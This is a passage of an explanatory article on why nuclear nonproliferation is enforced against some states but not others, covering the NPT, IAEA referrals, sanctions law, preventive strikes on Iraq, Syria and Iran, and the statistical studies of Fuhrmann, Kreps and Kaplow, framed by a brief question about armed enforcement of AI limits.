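# Selective enforcement of nuclear nonproliferation, and whether armed AI enforcement would repeat it

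## The rules against nuclear spread and who enforces them

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. It relies mostly on treaty promises, inspections and export controls, but governments also use sanctions, threats, sabotage or force to stop a state from getting the bomb. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Libya gave up its weapons program that December after years under sanctions. Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Yet no outside power now tries to remove the nuclear arsenals of Israel, India or Pakistan. The same is true in practice of North Korea, although sanctions on it continue. Critics call this selective enforcement, which means punishing some states for conduct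 that is accepted in others.

There are three common explanations for selective enforcement. On the retaliation view, enforcers hold back when the target could inflict unacceptable damage in return. On the threat view, they act against states that seem likely to use the weapon or behave aggressively. On the alliance view, their response depends on what else they want from the target. The dispute now matters beyond nuclear policy because some writers propose that governments enforce limits on advanced AI by military means, and the nuclear record is an obvious place to look for evidence of who would be targeted.

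### The treaty

The central rule is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

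In Article II, those other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek help making them. In Article III, they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. In exchange, Article IV confirms their right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The five also promise, in Article I, not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else build them.

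Kittrie (2007), a former US State Department attorney, calls this a grand bargain in his legal study *Averting Catastrophe*. Inspectors check the promise not to build a bomb, but the duty to disarm has no deadline, inspector or penalty. Cirincione (2005) writes in *Enforcing Compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that most countries by then believed the five did not intend to keep their side. Still, the members knew the terms when they joined, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. The bargain has also held better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. By Kittrie's count, the number rose only from six to seven between 1970 and 1995, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on their soil to Russia.

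A member can come very close to building a bomb without breaking the treaty. The equipment that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons, and on the usual reading of Article IV, a state may own such equipment as long as its purpose is peaceful. Article X then lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Cirincione complained that a country could use Article IV to get close to a bomb and then use Article X to leave the treaty without penalty.

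North Korea is the only state that has tried to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It threatened to leave in 1993, but other members persuaded it to stay. In 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing and that it had nuclear weapons. Kittrie records that the UN Security Council responded to neither announcement. Governments have never settled whether the withdrawal took legal effect. Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

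India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so their arsenals do not violate it. India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. Israel probably had a usable weapon by the middle of 1967 but has never acknowledged one. To join, all three would have to disarm, or the members would have to amend the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. An amendment requires the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states and a majority of all members.

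Some lawyers argued in the 1990s that nonproliferation had become customary law, which binds even states that haven't signed a treaty. Kittrie doubts it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found no comprehensive legal ban even on threatening or using nuclear weapons, and if use is not always unlawful, possession can hardly be. Part of the selectivity therefore comes from the law itself. A secret enrichment plant is a breach for Iran, which joined the nonproliferation treaty, but was not one for Pakistan, which did not. Miller and Scheinman, in *Israel, India, and Pakistan*, likewise argue that Israel and Iran are not legally equivalent, since only Iran took on the obligation. This answers the charge of legal inconsistency, but it does not explain why Israel, India and Pakistan faced such limited consequences for staying outside the treaty.

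### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII of the IAEA's founding Statute sets out what happens when a member is suspected of cheating. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board is made up of 35 governments, with designated seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. It decides such matters by simple majority, and no member has a veto. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency's own penalties would do little to stop a government determined to get a bomb. It can curtail technical assistance, ask for the return of equipment and materials, and suspend the state's rights of membership.

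Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, notes that non-compliance has no accepted definition and that the term appears in neither the NPT nor the standard safeguards agreement. Under the standard agreement, the Board may report a state if the agency is "not able to verify" that all the material it should be safeguarding has stayed out of weapons, even if inspectors have not found a weapon. The drafters chose this wording because diversion would often be too hard to prove. Carlson adds that the Board cannot treat every unexplained activity as a weapons program and should ask whether diversion is more likely than not. But governments make this judgment, and a loose standard lets them treat one state more harshly than another.

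They also have some latitude over timing, because the Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline. The Director General reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations, but the Board did not send the case to the Council until 2006. The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025 and waited fifteen months before referring it (The Express Tribune, 2026).

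Up to 2022 the agency had reported six states: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). All six were NPT members when their cases arose. India, Israel and Pakistan are not on the list because they never accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, so inspectors could not find them in breach of such a commitment.

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force once it identifies a threat to international peace, even against states outside the NPT. In January 1992 its president declared on the members' behalf that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is such a threat. Kittrie reads the declaration as notice that the Council could punish proliferation whether or not it broke a treaty. The Council therefore had the authority to sanction India and Pakistan when they tested nuclear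 weapons in 1998, but it passed a resolution condemning the tests and imposed no sanctions.

A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it. The permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the same five countries that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Each can block action against itself or a friendly country.

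After Iran was referred to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it refused. Kittrie considered the first two rounds of sanctions among the weakest the Council had ever enacted, but Russia and China did not veto them. The Council suspended the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to a United Nations meeting summary, a "snapback" mechanism would restore them automatically unless the Council voted to continue the relief. This unusual safeguard meant that a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, the Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned.

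By 2026 the permanent members no longer agreed even on whether those sanctions were in force. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again, chiefly because it had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged Council action unlikely because of this opposition. Eight days later a US draft to renew the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions won eleven votes, but Russia and China vetoed it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that Russia argued the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025 and had taken the whole subject off the Council's agenda. France replied that snapback had already revived the older sanctions.

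Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate every veto, though it cannot override one. It met on 1 October, and China's delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The head of the IAEA asked Iran for access when the Council took up the new referral on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move that preceded this meeting as largely symbolic.

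### Sanctions and force without the Council

A government that cannot get a resolution, or does not want to wait for one, can act alone, usually by imposing sanctions under its own laws. American sanctions laws matter most because so many countries want American aid, credit and arms.

The Symington Amendment of 1976 bars US economic and military aid to any country that supplies or acquires uranium-enrichment technology without putting all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 sets a similar bar on aid to countries that trade in reprocessing technology, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. It also penalizes any non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device, and since 1994 those penalties have covered loans and credits as well as aid. Because US law defines that status by the NPT's 1967 cutoff, India and Pakistan counted as non-nuclear-weapon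 states when they tested in May 1998, although neither had joined the treaty. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 applied only to Pakistan and allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would reduce the risk of its getting one.

The law makes these penalties close to automatic, but the president must first determine that a forbidden transfer or test has taken place. Congress has also provided waivers, which let the president set aside sanctions that a statute would otherwise require. A country that receives a waiver can keep its enrichment plant and still get aid. Under the Symington Amendment, for instance, the president may continue aid after certifying that a cutoff would seriously harm vital American interests and that the country has given reliable assurances that it will not acquire nuclear weapons. Waivers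 can be defended on the grounds that a penalty nobody can lift is useless in a negotiation, but they also allow Washington to treat two countries differently for the same conduct without breaking its own law.

The NPT does not authorize a member to attack another for cheating, and its preamble recalls the UN Charter's general ban on the threat or use of force. The Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. A preventive strike, which aims to stop a future capability when no attack is imminent, does not fit easily into either exception. Governments that carry out such strikes usually claim self-defence, and many lawyers reject the claim. The Arms Control Association, for example, calls the June 2025 strikes on Iran illegal. The Security Council would have to respond to an illegal strike, but a permanent member can be expected to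 veto action against itself or an ally.

### What the complaint of a double standard runs together

Miller and Scheinman, writing during the George W. Bush administration, report the Middle Eastern version of the complaint, which is that Washington accepts Israel's nuclear weapons but strongly opposes any of its neighbours having them. People who make this complaint often have more than one contrast in mind.

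One divide in enforcement is between strong states and weak ones. The five recognized nuclear powers keep their arsenals and their vetoes, and nobody sanctions them for neglecting Article VI. Another is between states that already have the bomb and states that do not. A state crosses that line, the nuclear threshold, when others believe it can use at least one nuclear weapon, so that attacking it risks nuclear retaliation. A poor and isolated country can cross it, as North Korea did.

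The remaining contrast is between friends and adversaries. Miller and Scheinman think this one has governed American policy wherever prevention failed. They say the basic question was whether a regime supported or opposed US interests, and more precisely whether officials could imagine it attacking the United States with the weapons. These are two different tests, since a government can be harmless without being useful, or useful but still alarming. Relations also change. Cirincione names Pakistan, Israel and Iraq as countries where the United States routinely put other interests ahead of preventing proliferation, and Iraq later became the target of the heaviest enforcement.

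| State | NPT standing | Nuclear weapons | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Member | None | Courted in the 1980s, enemy from 1990 |
| Syria | Member | None | Adversary when Israel struck in 2007 |
| Libya | Member | None | Adversary until it disarmed |
| Iran | Member | None | Adversary since 1979 |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | Yes | Adversary |
| Israel | Never joined | Yes, unacknowledged | Close ally |
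| India | Never joined | Yes | Distant in the Cold War, later a partner |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Yes | Ally at intervals |

Iran is weaker than the United States, has no bomb and is an adversary, so its treatment fits all three contrasts and cannot by itself show which of them matters. Countries that fit only some of the contrasts are more useful. North Korea is weak and hostile but armed. India, Israel and Pakistan are also armed, but they are not great powers. None has a permanent seat on the Security Council or is among the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognizes, and each was far weaker than the United States when it set out to build a bomb. Great-power privilege therefore cannot explain why other countries tolerate their arsenals.

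Possession explains somewhat more, since it gives outsiders a reason not to attack these countries today. But each country spent years developing its first weapon, and during that time it could not have answered a strike with nuclear weapons. Miller and Scheinman write that American opposition in that period was sometimes significant but "rarely sustained". Tolerance of the three therefore needs another explanation, which may differ by country. For Pakistan, Miller and Scheinman point to the war in Afghanistan. Washington cut off aid over uranium enrichment in 1979 and suspended the sanctions two years later, when it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army.

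## The case that enforcement binds only states that cannot retaliate

People as different as Indian officials, American critics of intervention, and Iranian members of parliament hold some version of the retaliation view.

### The argument in its holders' words

Jaswant Singh (1998), a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended India's 1998 nuclear tests a few months later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh argued that the five recognized nuclear powers clearly believe in deterrence, since they insist on keeping their weapons. Four of them protected a group of countries stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok, an American guarantee covered Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and China had its own weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia were left unprotected. Singh called this "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and asked "by what reasoning" deterrence would not work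 in India.

Singh also complained that nuclear powers face no penalty for helping others get the bomb. He wrote that China had supplied Pakistan and that the Clinton administration was still willing to certify that China was not proliferating. Singh was writing about an unequal right to protection and hardly discussed air strikes. But he treated nuclear weapons as a "currency of force and power", and on that premise a country without them has to follow rules that others make.

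*How Washington Encourages Nuclear Proliferation* (Carpenter 2013), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, lists what happened to American adversaries that had no bomb: NATO bombed Serbia until it gave up control of Kosovo, the United States invaded Iraq, and NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi after he had abandoned his nuclear program. After the 1991 Gulf War, a senior Indian military official reportedly said the lesson was "Don't fight the United States unless you have nuclear weapons." The quarrel with Serbia had nothing to do with proliferation, so Carpenter's claim is that a state without the bomb is exposed to American force in any dispute, not just one over nuclear weapons. Carpenter concedes that India armed mainly because of Pakistan and China, that Pakistan armed mainly because of India, and that Iran would have had regional reasons to want a bomb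 anyway.

The war with Iran has revived the argument in blunter form. "Either you get the bomb, or you bow", wrote Madajian (2026) in *Washington's War in Iran Will Encourage Nuclear Proliferation*. Kim Jong Un said that the "present situation clearly proves" North Korea was right to keep its arsenal, according to The Independent (Uganda) (2026). *Nuclear deterrence* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports politicians in Iran arguing that enemies would not dare attack the country if it had nuclear weapons. It also quotes the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council saying that the leadership was debating whether to keep its pre-war nuclear doctrine. These statements are good evidence that leaders believe the retaliation view or find it useful to say so. They are weaker evidence that it is true, because leaders may have other reasons to assert it, such as Kim's need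 to justify his arsenal.

The reasoning behind the slogans is older. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American international relations theorist Waltz (1981) distinguished an early stage of nuclear development, when a country clearly cannot make a weapon, from an advanced stage, when outsiders cannot be sure whether it has any. An attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation until the advanced stage, and Waltz found preventive strikes on states that have or may have nuclear weapons "hard to imagine".

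An attacker would need to be certain of destroying all of its target's nuclear weapons. In 1962 the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz thought a small state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let other governments guess at the total. He argued that a country can sensibly attack in a conventional war if it thinks success is probable, but would have to think success assured before attacking a nuclear-armed enemy.

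### The enforcer's decision as a rule

This reasoning can take the form of a rule for the enforcer, meaning the government that is considering a strike. It attacks when

p × B > C + r × L

Here p is the chance that the strike works, and B is the value to the enforcer of the delay it would bring. C is the direct cost, including diplomatic damage as well as aircraft and crews, r is the chance of severe retaliation, and L is the loss if it comes. B covers only a delay because a bombed country can usually start again. As Waltz pointed out, an attacker that wants more has to keep bombing or occupy the country.

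This example uses invented numbers to compare the risk of attacking a state before and after it acquires nuclear weapons. Before, the enforcer estimates a 20% chance of a retaliatory missile barrage that would do 50 units of damage. After, it estimates only a 5% chance of retaliation, but the retaliation would be a nuclear strike on one of its cities that would do 2,000 units of damage.

| | Before the threshold | After the threshold |
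|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (p × B) | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| Direct cost (C) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected retaliation (r × L) | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 |
| Total expected cost | 20 | 110 |
| Decision | Attack | Hold back |

In this example, the decision to attack reversed even though retaliation became less likely. After the threshold, any chance of a nuclear reply above 2.5% is enough to stop the attack, which is the arithmetic behind Waltz's remark that a low probability of a highly destructive reply is enough to deter. In practice p would probably fall too, making an attack even less attractive, because a strike that once had only to wreck a reactor would now have to find the weapons as well.

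The rule can include the rival explanations. An enforcer that thinks a government is menacing will put a higher value on delaying its bomb, which raises B. An enforcer that needs the target's help elsewhere will count the loss of that help in C. The retaliation view is therefore that differences in r × L explain most of the variation in which states get attacked.

In *More Will Be Worse*, a reply to Waltz, Sagan disputes that governments calculate like this. He argues that military officers favour preventive war more than civilians do, because their training inclines them to think war is better now than later and they give less weight to its political and diplomatic costs. Where officers strongly influence policy, a state might attack even if the expected costs exceeded the gains.

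*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, by Bas and Coe, raises a different difficulty. In its formal model, two states bargain repeatedly, and they do not go to war once the state seeking nuclear weapons has them. The proof assumes only that war does both sides some harm, so that some settlement is better for both than fighting. An attack meant to keep a state from getting the bomb also loses its purpose once the state has it. Strikes might therefore stop at that point even if fear of nuclear retaliation played a small part, and counting which states get bombed cannot by itself show how much that fear matters.

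### What should follow if the view is right

Between the discovery of a weapons program and the point when the state crosses the nuclear threshold, others can attack the program without risking nuclear retaliation. If enforcement binds only states that cannot retaliate, attacks should cluster in this period.

The record of attacks on nuclear programs mostly fits the claim that enforcement binds only states that cannot retaliate. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the strikes on Iran, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which governments targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without the bomb. He lists only one attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities, in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. But many of the other attacks came during wars already under way, so not all of them were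 decisions to go to war over a nuclear program.

Sobek, Foster and Robison looked for the same pattern across countries. They found that a state's risk of attack grows as it gets closer to the bomb and drops dramatically once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never tried. This weakens the case for the bomb as a route to safety, since on average getting one appears to remove a danger that the attempt created. States that want nuclear weapons may also be in more dangerous regions to begin with, which would keep their risk up. Other statistical work gives the view less support. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, by Bell and Miller, finds more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs of states where only one has nuclear weapons.

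An enforcer will find it hard to pick the best moment to strike during the exposed period. An early attack is easier but leaves the target years to rebuild, while waiting gives the target time to spread its work over more sites. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility whose loss would set back the whole program, whereas Iran had at least half a dozen that an attacker would probably need to destroy. The enforcer also cannot be sure when the period ends. Waltz wrote that Egypt could not know whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty warheads, or how many days Israel needed to assemble one. This doubt may protect a state shortly before it has a weapon, but it may also persuade an enemy to strike at once. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* treats the ability to build a bomb as a source of influence in some conditions and of instability in others.

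A government that understands its position should keep the program secret to delay the start of the exposed period, and build quickly to end it sooner. Waltz expected Israel's 1981 raid to make Arab programs "all the more secretive and circumspect". Secrecy also lowers p. Some Iraqi nuclear facilities survived the 1991 bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

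Courtney (2025), in *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators*, draws the opposite lesson from the June 2025 strikes on Iran. He argues that American willingness to use force makes a bomb look harder to build to any government considering it. Both lessons are consistent with the rule that enforcement binds only states that cannot retaliate. Strikes make having a bomb more attractive but building one more dangerous, so a state has reason not to start if it expects to be vulnerable for a long time before it finishes, and reason to hurry if it expects that time to be short.

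Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state can acquire nuclear weapons only if it is strong compared with its enemies or protected by a powerful ally. A weak state with a fully reliable ally does not need a bomb, so the states that succeed are strong states and weak states whose allies protect them without guaranteeing everything they care about. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro conclude that weak states without protectors "cannot get" nuclear weapons. This extends the retaliation view to the years before a state has nuclear weapons, when conventional forces must deter attack. It also partly supports the alliance view, because a state that survives those years under a patron's protection has not deterred attack by itself.

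The view also implies that a state which disarms gives up protection. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) notes that Iraq and Libya abandoned their weapons programs and suffered military action, while North Korea built weapons and has so far avoided it. But neither Iraq nor Libya ever had a bomb, so they gave up only the prospect of a deterrent. Ukraine is a closer test because it gave up warheads. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran's nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* asks whether Russia would have risked a full-scale invasion of a nuclear-armed Ukraine, and says that nobody can prove the answer. Losing protection matters only to a state that somebody wants to attack, and no one has invaded Belarus or Kazakhstan, which also gave up their warheads.

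### Conventional and economic retaliation

A state can do serious harm without nuclear weapons, and its threat of conventional retaliation is more believable than a nuclear one, but the most damage it could do is lower. In the table, expected retaliation before the threshold would have to rise from 10 to more than 50 to deter the enforcer. Artillery and missiles can reach that level only if the enforcer thinks heavy losses are likely, whereas a nuclear weapon can reach it even if the enforcer thinks its use is very unlikely.

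Israel launched its June 2025 campaign against Iran even though Israeli assessments on the eve of the attack projected heavy civilian casualties from Iranian retaliation, according to 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026). South Korean presidents, by contrast, opposed strikes on the North even before it had a bomb. 38 North attributes the difference chiefly to how much harm each country was willing to accept, but acknowledges that nearly all of South Korea lies within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles. In terms of the rule, the Israeli and South Korean decisions alone don't show whether South Korea faced a larger L or Israel put a larger B on stopping a program it regarded as a threat to its existence.

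The threat of economic retaliation also failed to prevent an attack. Fuhrmann had warned that Iran might answer a strike by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. The danger was well known, but the United States and Israel attacked anyway. Truthout's *The US-Israeli War on Iran Is Incentivizing Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the war, which began in February 2026, caused what the International Energy Agency called the "largest supply disruption in the history of the global oil market".

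Iran's economic leverage may have mattered more once the war was on. In September 2026 the columnist Marc Champion argued in *The US' Iran war forgot about nukes*, published in the Taipei Times, that there had been no meaningful proposal to keep Iran from a nuclear arsenal since a June memorandum promised 60 days of talks, and that attention had moved to reopening the strait. If Champion is right, Iran's leverage, which had failed to deter the attack, made the nuclear question a lower priority for the enforcer.

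### What would refute it

The retaliation view cannot be refuted if restraint always counts as proof that the enforcer feared retaliation and an attack as proof that it did not. A fair test requires estimates of r and L based on evidence that predates the decision, such as intelligence assessments or cabinet minutes. The Israeli casualty projections of 2025 are evidence of this kind, and they count against any version of the view in which the prospect of heavy conventional losses is enough to protect a state.

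The version limited to nuclear retaliation is harder to refute. A preventive attack on a state that the attacker believed had a usable bomb would refute it. Iraq's Scud attack on Dimona comes closest, but Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition and was hardly enforcing nonproliferation. Evidence that leaders planned such an attack and dropped it for reasons unrelated to retaliation would also weaken the view. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test.

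Restraint towards states without a bomb also bears on the argument. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. One reason India held back, by Fuhrmann's account, was the fear that "the international community would condemn us". Such condemnation belongs in C. This case alone does little to weaken the argument, since India also had Pakistani retaliation to think about, but if enforcers regularly spared exposed states for political reasons, r × L could not be the main explanation for selective enforcement.

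Sanctions need a separate test. Hardly any government would answer an aid cutoff with a nuclear weapon, so having the bomb should give little protection against sanctions. Continued sanctions on North Korea fit this rule, but it does not explain why the United States suspended sanctions on Pakistan in 1981, when Pakistan had no bomb and Washington had little to fear from it.

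## The case that force follows perceived threat

On the threat view, B, the value to the enforcer of delaying a program, varies more from case to case than any other term in the attack rule p × B > C + r × L. It is high when the program belongs to a likely aggressor and close to zero when it belongs to a friend.

The invented numbers used earlier show how this view differs from the retaliation view. With a 60% chance of success and total expected costs of 20, an enforcer should attack only if it values the delay at more than about 33 units. If it values the delay at 10, it should leave even a defenceless state alone. Once the target has a bomb and expected costs rise to 110, the delay must be worth more than about 183, but an enforcer that fears the state enough could still attack.

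### Aiming at owners rather than weapons

John Bolton, then the US undersecretary of state for arms control, responded to the charge of a double standard in November 2003. In *Interview With John Bolton*, Arms Control Today asked him whether a new American-led effort to intercept weapons shipments would cover Israel, India and Pakistan. He replied that the concern was rogue states and terrorist groups that threaten their neighbours, and that some states outside the treaties possess such weapons "legitimately". In a speech eight days later, *The Continuing Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Bolton (2003) called rogue states and terrorists "undeterred by conventional means". That claim matters because if a government can be deterred, others can live with its bomb as they live with Russia's, but if it can't, they have to stop it from getting one.

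On this view, selective enforcement makes sense because strikes are costly and dangerous, and nobody gains from attacking a country that will never use its weapons against the enforcer. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. A rule that treated every program alike would require either bombing those facilities or never attacking any country's program.

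Fuhrmann gives two reasons why a state fears a particular country's bomb. The first is past violence between the two countries. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and after Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin spoke of preventing another Holocaust. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow even to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. The second reason is the target's form of government. An autocrat can act on a whim because he is free of the legislatures and courts that restrain elected leaders. Brent Scowcroft, the US national security adviser during the 1991 Gulf War, thought Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous.

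Survey experiments suggest that voters reason the same way. Researchers told Americans and Britons about an unnamed country close to building nuclear weapons, and decided at random whether to call it a democracy. Respondents were significantly less willing to strike the democracy and saw it as less threatening. Some critics suspected that the word "democracy" merely made people picture a white population. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the critics' data and found that respondents were still less willing to strike democracies after race was taken into account. Voters don't order air strikes, but the experiments show that regime type can change public support for them even when the country has no name or history.

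### Sixty years of attacks and plans

The threat view can easily become circular, since anyone can call a country threatening after it has been bombed. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, avoided this by choosing signs of threat that can be measured without knowing whether an attack followed. They collected all the cases they could identify from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Each observation pairs a possible attacker with a possible target in one year, and counts as positive if such a case occurred between them that year.

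They expected three conditions to make an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and divergent foreign-policy interests. The statistical results supported this. The coefficient for past violent conflict was positive, at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, an estimate this far from zero would turn up in only about one in 200 samples.

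Fuhrmann and Kreps found very little support for the rival explanations. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter states. If r × L drove these decisions, countries able to hit back hard should have faced fewer attacks and fewer plans to attack them. Worry about international condemnation also did not appear to affect states' willingness to strike. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that governments accept substantial harm when they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. Israel's decision in June 2025 to strike Iran despite projections of heavy civilian casualties fits this finding well.

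But the study covers targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. It compares stronger and weaker conventional retaliation, so it cannot show whether a nuclear arsenal protects its owner. The finding weakens the broad claim that enforcement stops wherever a target can do serious harm, but it has almost no bearing on the narrower claim about nuclear retaliation.

Counting plans and attacks as the same outcome can also hide the effect of deterrence. Suppose a government feels threatened, orders plans for a strike, and then drops them because it expects to lose too much in retaliation. The data would still record a positive outcome, just as if it had attacked. Fear of the target would then predict positive outcomes even if fear of retaliation decided which plans went ahead.

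This seems to have happened at least twice. In a later chapter, Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military costs were too high. Defense Secretary William Perry and others had been prepared to risk a war during the 1994 North Korean crisis. Fuhrmann also lists the chance of success and the costs of attacking among the factors that may affect strikes, but he concedes in a note that many of these factors were not statistically significant in the 2010 analysis. The two findings are compatible if threat mostly determines which strikes governments plan, and cost helps determine which plans they carry out.

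Separating plans from attacks would leave very few attacks to study. The data contain only 12 observations since 1957 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities, and most of the attacks since 1941 came during wars. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012), written for a general audience, counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Only the raid on Iraq falls within the period of the statistical study. A violent history predicts wartime attacks almost by definition, so we can learn little from that link about how a government at peace chooses its targets.

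The record of planned attacks also complicates the finding about autocracies. Every country without the bomb that suffered a strike was undemocratic, but Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered attacking India's nuclear installations in 1984. Democracies can also frighten their enemies, and those that escaped attack may have done so because they had weak opponents or strong allies, not because they were democratic.

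The third condition, divergent interests, is even harder to count as evidence for the threat view. A government whose foreign policy differs from the enforcer's may be more dangerous, but it is also less useful as a partner. The alliance view therefore makes the same prediction, and this part of the result does not help distinguish between the two views.

In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied the theory to Iran. They thought Iran's authoritarian government explained why Israel and the United States were considering a strike, but that an attack was less likely than press coverage implied because neither country had a history of overt war with Iran. They noted that two successive heads of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had suggested that an Iranian bomb would not threaten Israel's existence. Israel and the United States did attack in 2025, but Israel and Iran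 had exchanged direct missile and air strikes the year before, so the attack is consistent with the theory. However, the theory does not explain that earlier violence, which the dispute over Iran's nuclear program had helped to cause.

Fox and colleagues reran the original study's code on its data in 2020, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. They obtained a coefficient of 2.844962 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.005768, which matches the published figures. This rules out a reporting error in that coefficient, but the rerun added no new cases and did not test whether the original researchers had classified the old ones correctly.

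### Treaty membership as a sign of intentions

Past wars and regime type are crude guides to what a government would do with a bomb. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow looks for a better guide in the agreements a state has joined. Joining one treaty shows only that a state prefers it to nothing. When several treaties differ in strictness, the point at which a state stops joining shows more. For example, a government that accepts standard IAEA inspections can accept or decline the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

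Kaplow gave every state a yearly score for its support of nonproliferation, based on its decisions about joining 22 nuclear agreements. The scores come from a statistical method that political scientists often apply to votes in legislatures. It treats each decision to join as a vote and estimates how much each treaty reveals about that support. Kaplow then compared about 30,000 yearly pairs of states between 1957 and 2001 in which the second state had nuclear weapons or was trying to get them. One state threatened or imposed sanctions in 0.6% of the pairs, and considered or carried out an attack in 0.1%.

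States with better scores were punished less. Among pairs already at some risk, the chance of sanctions was about 9 percentage points lower when the score was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below, and the chance that a state would consider an attack was about 10 points lower. The table converts the estimates from two of Kaplow's models into odds, which for such rare events are almost the same as probabilities.

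| Characteristic | Odds of sanctions | Odds of an attack, considered or carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One more point on the nonproliferation score | × 0.6 | × 0.55 |
| Ongoing conflict between the two states | × 2.7 | × 104 |
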